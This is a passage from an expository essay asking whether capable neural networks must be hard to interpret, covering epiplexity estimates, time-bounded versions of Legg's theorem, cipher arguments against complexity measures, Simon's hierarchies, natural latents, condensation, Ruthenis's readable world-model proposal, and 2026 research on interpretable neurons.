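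The more rigorous method trains a student network on data that a teacher network generates, and adds up how much their predictions differ. This gives an actual encoding of the student. According to *Requential Coding* (2026), measuring the encoding's length takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. The simpler estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods usually rank datasets in a similar order. Like file compressors, neither method gives a lower bound.

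### Structure in the output of a tiny program

A very short program can produce data from which a learner with limited computing time can extract a lot of structure. In an elementary cellular automaton, a row of cells changes step by step, and each cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so a rule takes eight bits to specify. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps under three different rules.

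| Rule | Progress in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | quickly reaches the best possible loss | low | low |
| 30 | none | close to the maximum | close to zero |
| 54 | slow but continuing | medium | high |

To someone with unlimited time, all three datasets are equally simple, since applying the rule 48 times gives the answer. The networks were too limited to do this for rule 54, but they could still partly predict the result. Rule 54 produces patterns called gliders that move along the row and collide in regular ways, and a network can use these regularities as a shortcut.

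Another experiment with rule 54 tested the effect of giving the learner more computing power. Some networks had to predict the row after 64 steps directly, while others also wrote out every fourth row along the way. With little computation, the direct approach was better, and its estimated epiplexity grew as the networks learned more regularities. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step approach suddenly became better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably learned to apply the simple rule repeatedly, so they no longer needed those regularities.

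The order of the data matters too. Predicting a chess game's final position from its moves is straightforward, but inferring the moves from the final position is much harder. Networks trained to infer the moves had higher epiplexity when given enough computing power. After further training, they were no better at chess puzzles than networks trained on the usual order, but much better at judging which side was ahead.

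### Estimates for text, images and video

Finzi and colleagues also compared five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable, mostly the exact brightness of individual pixels.

For larger datasets, they combined the simpler method with published scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. If β and D₀ are constants for each kind of data and D is the number of tokens, the estimated epiplexity approaches

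β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

as the computing budget grows. Putting their constants into this formula and converting the results to bits gives the following estimates for a trillion tokens.

| Data | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 billion bits | 2.7 trillion bits |
| Images of 32 × 32, in compressed form | 14 billion bits | 4.8 trillion bits |
| Video, in compressed form | 7 billion bits | 1.7 trillion bits |
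| Images of 32 × 32, as raw pixels | 5 billion bits | 3.3 trillion bits |

These figures may be several times too high, because they rely on the simpler method. Even so, they support the pessimist in a way that the unbounded measures did not, because the estimated structure in text is enormous and grows about fivefold when the amount of text grows tenfold. At one bit per character, an English account of 90 billion bits would take about a million hours to read. A much shorter program might exist, such as one that simulates the physical processes behind the data, but nobody could ever run it.

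### Legg's bound with a time limit

Without a time limit, Legg's short predictor can learn every sequence of practical interest. Adding time limits to Legg's theorem doesn't show that a fast predictor must be larger, because his definition of learning allows any finite number of errors. A fast predictor might still have to be larger, because it must store what it has no time to work out, as chess programs do with endgame tables.

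Suppose the predictor may take at most k² steps for its kth guess, and it must learn every sequence that some program of up to n bits can print in at most k³ steps for the kth symbol. Legg's proof still shows that the predictor must have nearly n bits, because the sequence that defeats a shorter predictor requires only one guess and one flip per symbol and so stays within its time limit. However, once n is larger than the length of one fairly short program, no predictor within the time limit can learn all the sequences, however much information it stores. This program takes turns among all possible predictors, returning to each one infinitely often, and always writes the opposite of the current predictor's guess, so every predictor that keeps to the time limit makes infinitely many errors on the resulting sequence.

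Suppose the predictor has more time than the programs that generate the sequences, say k⁴ steps against k. We can speed up Legg's short predictor by having it run only programs of up to log₂(k) bits after reading k symbols, instead of up to k bits. There are about 2k of these, and running each one for long enough takes about k² steps, so the predictor stays within its time limit. The limit of log₂(k) bits eventually exceeds the length of any program that prints the sequence, so the predictor still makes only finitely many errors. It is both short and fast, but it can't run a 1,000-bit program until it has read 2^1000 symbols.

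A useful theorem therefore has to limit both the number of errors and the computing time. A short program with unlimited time can keep its errors to about n by using a vote like Solomonoff's. But if secure pseudorandom generators exist, no fast predictor can do noticeably better than chance on output from a secret seed, even with a large amount of information prepared in advance. A table of the outputs for every possible seed would make prediction possible, but for 256-bit seeds it would need about 10^77 entries. Storage can therefore replace computation in principle, but this doesn't show that any model we could build must be large.

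A theorem by Finzi and colleagues comes closer to supporting the pessimist. It concerns pairs made up of a random input and the scrambled output that a function with a fixed secret key produces from it. A program that contains the key can predict every output, but a fast program that is too short can't. Assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), they proved that the epiplexity of some such data grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. For a trillion bits, the logarithm is only about 40, so the guaranteed minimum is tiny compared with the billions of bits they estimate for text.

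The proof gives a much better bound under a stronger assumption. If every fast attack on the function has at most an exponentially small advantage over guessing, the minimum length of a fast program is proportional to the length of the key. A slow program can be far shorter if we choose the first key, in numerical order, for which every fast program below the minimum length fails. The slow program can find this key by exhaustive search, so it needs to contain only the search procedure and the key's length. Under this assumption, then, a program for some data can be short or fast, but not both. But these data are built around a hidden key, and the proof gives no reason to think that text or images resemble them.

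For natural data, it is plausible but unproven that a fast model has to be larger than a slow one. A short program could play perfect chess by searching every line of play, but it would take far too long. AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by having it play chess against itself, instead uses a network with tens of millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues suspect that there is no fixed limit on how much longer the best fast model can be than the program that generated the data, but they haven't proved it. Nor has anyone shown that a much smaller network couldn't play chess as well as AlphaZero.

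### Whether more structure makes a model harder to interpret

Even if capable models must contain a lot of structure, they may not be hard to interpret. None of these experiments tested whether more structure makes a model harder to interpret. Finzi and colleagues measured how well networks predicted data and handled new tasks, and DeMoss and colleagues measured accuracy and compressed size.

Grokking gives some reason to think that simpler networks are easier to understand. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113 once it has learned to generalise. It represents the numbers as waves and combines them using trigonometric identities. But this example compares a general rule with a set of memorised answers, so we can learn little from it about networks that have learned many general rules.

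The cellular automaton suggests that extra structure can even help a reader. A model that uses gliders and their collisions is longer than one that repeats an eight-bit rule 64 times, but someone who asks why a particular cell is a 1 may learn more from "two gliders collided here" than from all the intermediate rows.

Epiplexity also leaves out the effort of finding and understanding the structure. Its time limit applies to a program that predicts the data, not to a person studying the program. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) similarly argues that epiplexity measures how much structure is available to learn but not what is required to learn it.

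That effort depends on what the reader already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of simulated market data can fall sharply once the learner has the simulator's code. The estimate of 90 billion bits for text is for a network that starts with no knowledge of language or the world. Someone trying to understand a language model already knows much of what those bits describe, including spelling, grammar and many ordinary facts.

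## Structure that a reader can navigate

As we saw, enciphering Wikipedia makes it useless to a reader without the key but hardly changes its logical depth. The other three measures of complexity barely change either. This argument against using the measures to predict interpretability follows from their definitions, but nobody seems to have published it.

### A cipher that none of the measures detects

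Suppose we encrypt a file of weights, x, with a fast standard cipher and a 256-bit key, and call the result y. Suppose also that the key and the code for encrypting and decrypting total 10,000 bits.

Kolmogorov complexity (K) barely changes. The shortest program for x, followed by the cipher, prints y, and the shortest program for y, followed by the deciphering step, prints x. So K(x) and K(y) differ by at most 10,000 bits, which is less than a hundred-millionth of the 2.8 trillion bits in GPT-3's weights.

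The slow growth law already implies that logical depth stays nearly the same, but we can also show this directly. Take the fastest program for x that is at most c bits longer than the shortest, and add the cipher. The new program prints y and needs only a few minutes more, even for a file as large as GPT-3's. It is at most c + 20,000 bits longer than the shortest program for y, because the cipher adds 10,000 bits and K(y) may be 10,000 bits lower than K(x). Hence

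(depth of y at level c + 20,000) ≤ (depth of x at level c) + the time it takes to encipher x.

For sophistication, start with a good two-part description of x. If we add the cipher to its program, the program still halts on every input, and it produces y from the same data. The noise in x stays in the data, so

(sophistication of y at level c + 20,000) ≤ (sophistication of x at level c) + 10,000 bits.

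Effective complexity behaves the same way if there are no constraints. Given a good theory of x, a good theory of y is "draw a file from the theory of x, then encipher it with this key". The cipher never turns two different files into the same file, so the new theory has the same entropy as the old one, and y is exactly as typical of the new theory as x is of the old one. The new theory's description is at most 10,000 bits longer.

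Each argument also works in reverse, because anyone with the key can decrypt as easily as encrypt. Time limits make little difference, since a fast program can contain the key. Encrypting the text well would greatly change an estimate of epiplexity made by training a network, because the network would have to find the key and so would learn almost nothing. The definition of epiplexity, however, considers programs that already contain the key.

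The same inequalities can hold for software that runs, which may be a fairer comparison with a model than a file that doesn't. Programs called obfuscators rewrite working software so that it still runs but people can't follow it, for example by renaming variables and adding unnecessary steps. The inequalities hold for the rewritten software if the obfuscator is short and fast, and someone with its random seed can quickly undo the changes.

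So a proof that every capable model scores high on one of these measures would apply equally to well-organised models and to scrambled copies of them.

### Explanations that nobody can find

The enciphered file has a short explanation, which is to decipher it with a particular key and then read x. Someone with the key can do this in minutes. As far as anyone knows, someone without it can do little better than try the keys one by one. There are about 10^77 keys, so trying them all at a billion billion a second would take more than 10^51 years.

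A network may have a short explanation that nobody can find. Like time-bounded complexity, the four measures leave out the difficulty of finding a short explanation, which might be the main obstacle to interpreting a network.

### Hierarchies of nearly separate parts

The economist Herbert Simon gave an early account of what makes complex things understandable. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he argued that complex systems are often hierarchies, in which each part consists of smaller parts, as animals consist of organs and organs of cells. He explained this with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever a customer interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora makes stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so when interrupted she loses only the group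 she is working on. With a 1% chance of interruption for each part added, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps per watch on average, and Hora about 1,200.

Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the parts within each group affect one another strongly but the groups affect one another only weakly. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. To predict a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes, we need the temperatures of the other cubicles in its room but can ignore the rest of the building. To predict it over several days, we also need the average temperature of each of the other rooms.

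This property helps a reader see what to leave out. A good block cipher destroys it, because changing one bit in a block of the original file changes about half the bits in the corresponding encrypted block.

Simon's explanation doesn't clearly apply to neural networks. Tempus fails because interruptions destroy his work, whereas training adjusts the weights a little at a time and can stop and restart without losing anything. Networks may still become modular for other reasons. Simon also noted that if some important complex systems are not hierarchies, we may largely fail to observe or understand them. Science's success with hierarchies is therefore weak evidence about systems that nobody understands yet.

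### Concepts that translate between minds

Even if a network consists of nearly separate parts, those parts may not match any human concept. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. They treat concepts as *latent variables*, quantities that a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly, such as the bias of a coin.

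Let X₁ and X₂ be two sets of observations. A latent variable *mediates* between them if, once we know its value, learning X₁ doesn't help us predict X₂. It is *redundant* if we can work out its value from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A *natural latent* meets both conditions. Temperature is approximately a natural latent for two well-separated parts of a gas at equilibrium. We can measure it in either part, and once we know it, learning the exact state of the molecules in one part is practically no help in predicting the state of those in the other.

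For a simpler example, suppose someone flips a coin to choose red or blue and puts a card of that colour in each of two envelopes. Each card also has its own random number. The colour is a natural latent, because either card reveals it and the cards have nothing else in common. Bob might instead explain the envelopes using the colour together with the number on the first card. His variable also mediates, but it isn't redundant, because the second card doesn't reveal the first card's number. Still, anyone who knows Bob's variable knows the colour.

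Wentworth and Lorell prove that this is true in general. Any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant, because the mediator must contain whatever X₁ and X₂ share. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and both use latents that mediate. If Alice's latent is natural, she can work out its value from whichever latent Bob uses.

They also prove that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates. To be sure of a translation, Alice therefore needs a latent she can work out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the definition of redundancy.

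The theorems still hold approximately when their conditions hold only approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Knowing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

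Natural latents don't exist for every set of observations. Where they do, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. For example, if Bob enciphers the colour with a fixed key, his latent still determines Alice's, but she can't read it without the key. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have the hard task of working out which words refer to which latents.

### Storing information so that each question needs little of it

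A reader has to find the right concept among many, so it also matters how a model organises them. In 2025, Sam Eisenstat proposed a theory of how to organise concepts, called *condensation*. Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains it by imagining an information desk where clerks keep answers in notebooks, each labelled with the questions it is relevant to. A visitor asks all their questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook whose label lists any of them. The clerks aim only to minimise the total amount of text they fetch.

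Suppose visitors sometimes ask about both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. Both subjects use differential equations, so it is less wasteful to explain these once, in a third notebook that the clerk fetches for either subject, than to repeat the explanation in each subject's notebook. Useful abstractions get their own notebooks because answering questions then takes less work.

*Elementary condensation* works through a small example. A coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools. Three more flips each choose a word from that topic, "cat" or "dog" for animals and "hammer" or "saw" for tools. Together the three words contain four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. The table shows how many bits a clerk has to fetch under three filing systems. The first system is an addition to the original example.

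| Filing system | One word | Two words | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A separate notebook for each word | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| One notebook for the topic and one for each choice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The single notebook and the topic-based system both store four bits, so total length doesn't distinguish them. But someone who asks about one word has to read twice as much with the single notebook. The amount they have to read also depends on the labels. If the topic notebook's label leaves out the first word, that word's own notebook has to repeat the topic, and a question about the first two words requires reading four bits instead of three.

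A condensation is *perfect* if answering each question requires reading as little as possible. Eisenstat's main theorem states that two nearly perfect condensations of the same information must contain approximately the same concepts. If both are perfect, then for any set of questions, the contents of the notebooks in one whose labels include every question in the set determine the contents of the corresponding notebooks in the other.

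Demski points out that perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. For example, suppose that two bits are coin flips and a third records whether they match. Any two determine the third, so all three contain only two bits of information. But no two of them have any information in common to put in a shared notebook. If answering a question about any single bit requires reading only one bit, answering a question about all three requires reading three.

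In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat discusses when the concepts in two systems match one to one. Among other things, for any two concepts in a system, we must be able to work out each one's value from the observations that it affects and the other doesn't. Pictures may not satisfy this condition. A good description of a tree might have one concept for its overall shape and others for its branches, but we may be unable to tell the overall shape without looking at a large branch. In such cases the match may be looser, with a few concepts from one system together determining each concept in the other.

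Condensation detects some kinds of scrambling. If a cipher mixes all the notebooks together, the clerk has to fetch everything to answer any question. But if we encipher each notebook separately and put the cipher and key in a notebook that the clerk always fetches, the amount fetched for each question rises by at most 10,000 bits, however large the library is. The theory assumes that clerks can follow any instructions perfectly and ignores how much work this takes. It therefore measures how much a reader has to fetch, but not whether the reader can understand it, which navigability also requires.

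### Ruthenis's case for a readable world-model

Ruthenis bases the proposal in *Research Agenda* on how people think. Working memory holds only a few things at a time, but people can understand organisms, economies and large programs by chunking, which means learning the parts separately and then understanding the whole in terms of them. People can also reason from the whole down to one part. To predict how a geopolitical event will affect an acquaintance's job, they can work out its effect on the economy and then on that person's employer, ignoring every other company. Ruthenis concludes that people can understand the world through steps that are each simple given the previous ones, and that this is a fact about the world as well as about people.

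He then argues that a powerful enough compressor would find the same structure. It would save space by storing shared information once, at a higher level, so the shortest description of the world would be a hierarchy. Ruthenis would measure the description's length in a language that people can read, such as Python. If Python is poorly suited to describing the world, the compressor could use some of its bits to define a better language. He expects those definitions to be short and to build on one another, because defining the language with a neural network would use bits for every weight. A reader could trace any term's definition back to ordinary Python and then work forwards.

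The best compression is probably not always easy to navigate. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski gives the example of a weather diary. If half the days are sunny, a quarter cloudy and a quarter rainy, the best code is 0 for sun, 10 for cloud and 11 for rain, and every day has its own symbols. But if the three kinds of weather are equally common, the best code has to mix several days in a single bit. Giving each day its own symbols would make the diary only about 5% longer, but a process that minimizes only length would still mix them.

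Unlimited computing time causes another problem. If the laws of physics are simple, the shortest description of the world may consist of those laws and a starting state, with no mention of cells or companies. Ruthenis conceded this when a commenter raised it, but later suggested that high-level structure would still save bits if we can record the starting state only to limited precision, because the missing digits would act like a continuing supply of randomness.

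### The cost of a readable language

Ruthenis also relies on the fact that translating a program between universal languages adds at most a fixed amount to its length. That added length is an interpreter, which doesn't make the program any easier to read. The bound also covers only length. An interpreter makes every step slower, and finding a readable program of similar length could take far longer than running it.

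Restricting the language to make programs more readable can remove even the limit on their length. Manuel Blum proved in *On the Size of Machines* (1967) that programs in a restricted language can be vastly longer than equivalent programs in a general one. His result applies when every program in the restricted language stops on every input, as in a language without open-ended loops, a checker can recognise the language's programs, and the language can express any finite table.

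We can now number all R programs of up to 2^10,000 bits and define a function on the numbers i. If i is the number of one of these programs, the function runs that program on i and returns 0 or 1, whichever differs from the program's answer. For larger numbers it returns 0. The function disagrees with every program on the list, so its shortest R program has more than 2^10,000 bits. Such a program exists, since R can store the finitely many answers in a table. A Python program for the same function needs only an interpreter for R, the number 2^10,000 and a few more lines, which might take 10,000 bits. Replacing 2^10,000 with a tower of powers would greatly increase the gap between the R and Python programs while barely lengthening the Python one.

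Blum's theorem doesn't apply to Python, because Python is universal. The functions the theorem concerns are also contrived, and nobody has shown that a good description of the world resembles them. But a readable translation needs a rule about how the program is written. A weak rule, such as a requirement that every function fit on one page, would still allow the alien program, cut into page-sized pieces. A rule strict enough to exclude it might restrict the language so much that the fixed limit on added length no longer applies.

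### Objections to readable models

Wyeth gives a more general reason to expect powerful models to be unreadable. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, he suggests that someone could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would come to look like noise as it learned and modified itself. Maximally compressed data look like noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. If understanding is a kind of compression, a system that understands a great deal should look random from outside. Wyeth describes this as intuitive speculation.

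Networks probably aren't close to maximally compressed, which weakens the argument. Engineers routinely store language models' weights in four bits each instead of sixteen, with little loss in performance. A model with that much spare capacity could use some of it for organisation, as the weather diary could with 5% more space. Whether training uses the capacity this way is a separate question.

Kaarel Hänni doubts that we could design a system with a fixed structure that we understand and let it learn only the content. An example is a program that starts from given axioms and deduces theorems by known rules. Hänni argues that such a system will either achieve nothing impressive with any realistic amount of computing power, or succeed in a way that we don't understand. If we thought we understood it in the second case, we would be confusing knowledge of the rules with knowledge of what they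 produce. Someone could know a universe's laws and starting state without understanding the life that arises in it.

This objection is a good one against anyone who thinks a tidy filing system is enough, because a library's catalogue doesn't explain its books. But Ruthenis wants the learning process to produce the structure along with the content, rather than fixing the structure in advance, and he leaves open how that process would work. The disagreement is about whether each piece would be simple for someone who had learned the earlier ones. Human science gives Ruthenis some support, though only in subjects where people have already succeeded.

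His evidence from human minds also has a weakness, because people can't inspect all of their own knowledge. One commenter gave the sentence "I put the large box inside of the smaller box", which people immediately see is impossible, without working through a proof. A doctor may recognise a disease from a scan without being able to say how. Ruthenis accepts that parts of human world-models may be accessible only through intuition. He replies that a model we understood as well as our own would be good enough, and that we could keep asking for explanations of its explanations. But people use their intuitions through the brains that learned them, which doesn't show that someone else could read those intuitions from a written description.

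Other commenters worry that readable models would be less capable. One argued that a powerful world-model needs goals, because it could learn endlessly about something as trivial as wrinkled shirts, and only an agent with goals can decide what is worth knowing. Ruthenis answered that people could supply the goals by choosing the data and the questions. In the discussion of Demski's review, a reader listed as a standard worry that interpretable AI won't be competitive. Demski found some hope in the way condensation derives organisation from usefulness, since a system that can fetch only a little information at a time benefits from organising it well. Neither reply shows that a readable model could match a network trained only to perform well.

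### What researchers find in trained networks

Much of a language model's computation takes place in units called neurons. For years, researchers considered individual neurons hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If the packing is arbitrary, the network is a little like an enciphered file that researchers have to decipher before they can read it. They usually try to do this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents the first one's activity using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

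*Elementary condensation* uses Eisenstat's score to compare such methods. On artificial data with seven known concepts, a sparse autoencoder came 86% of the way to the best possible score. On openings of children's stories, it beat principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, and a set of random features. The autoencoder's top feature detected the phrase "once upon a time there was a". But when the shared concept was the text's first word, which was one of fifty, principal component analysis scored better, because the autoencoder had split the concept into many separate features such as "the first word is gym". The experiments did not test Eisenstat's theorem, which predicts that two good systems will agree on their concepts.

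In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for some of the best-known evidence. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape they share. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the network's last layer. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also estimates that, if positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90% of neurons in a language model have one main function.

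The following month, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied an open language model with 35 billion parameters that uses only some groups of neurons, called "experts", for each token. When they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also report that short descriptions of neurons can be used to predict when those neurons will be active. Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a network's activity about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

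In a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

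These results are evidence against the view that networks store concepts arbitrarily, but not everyone accepts the larger conclusion. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of ARC thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but notes that outsiders can't tell whether the methods apply to AI companies' private designs. A small average loss may also hide rare failures, which safety teams are often looking for.

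A complete account of one prediction also gets longer as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token if their loss could rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary models (those that aren't mixture-of-experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token.

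Readable neurons make a network more decomposable, but a reader also has to find the ones that matter. If a model has forty layers and needs 320 neurons in each, a single token involves 12,800 neurons, and an unorganized list of their labels would be hard to navigate. Circuit tracing, which works backwards from an output to the parts that caused it, could help readers find the relevant neurons, and Arora and colleagues have built a tool that does this. But readers would also need to understand how the parts work together, which ARC's researchers couldn't fully do even for a network with sixteen units.
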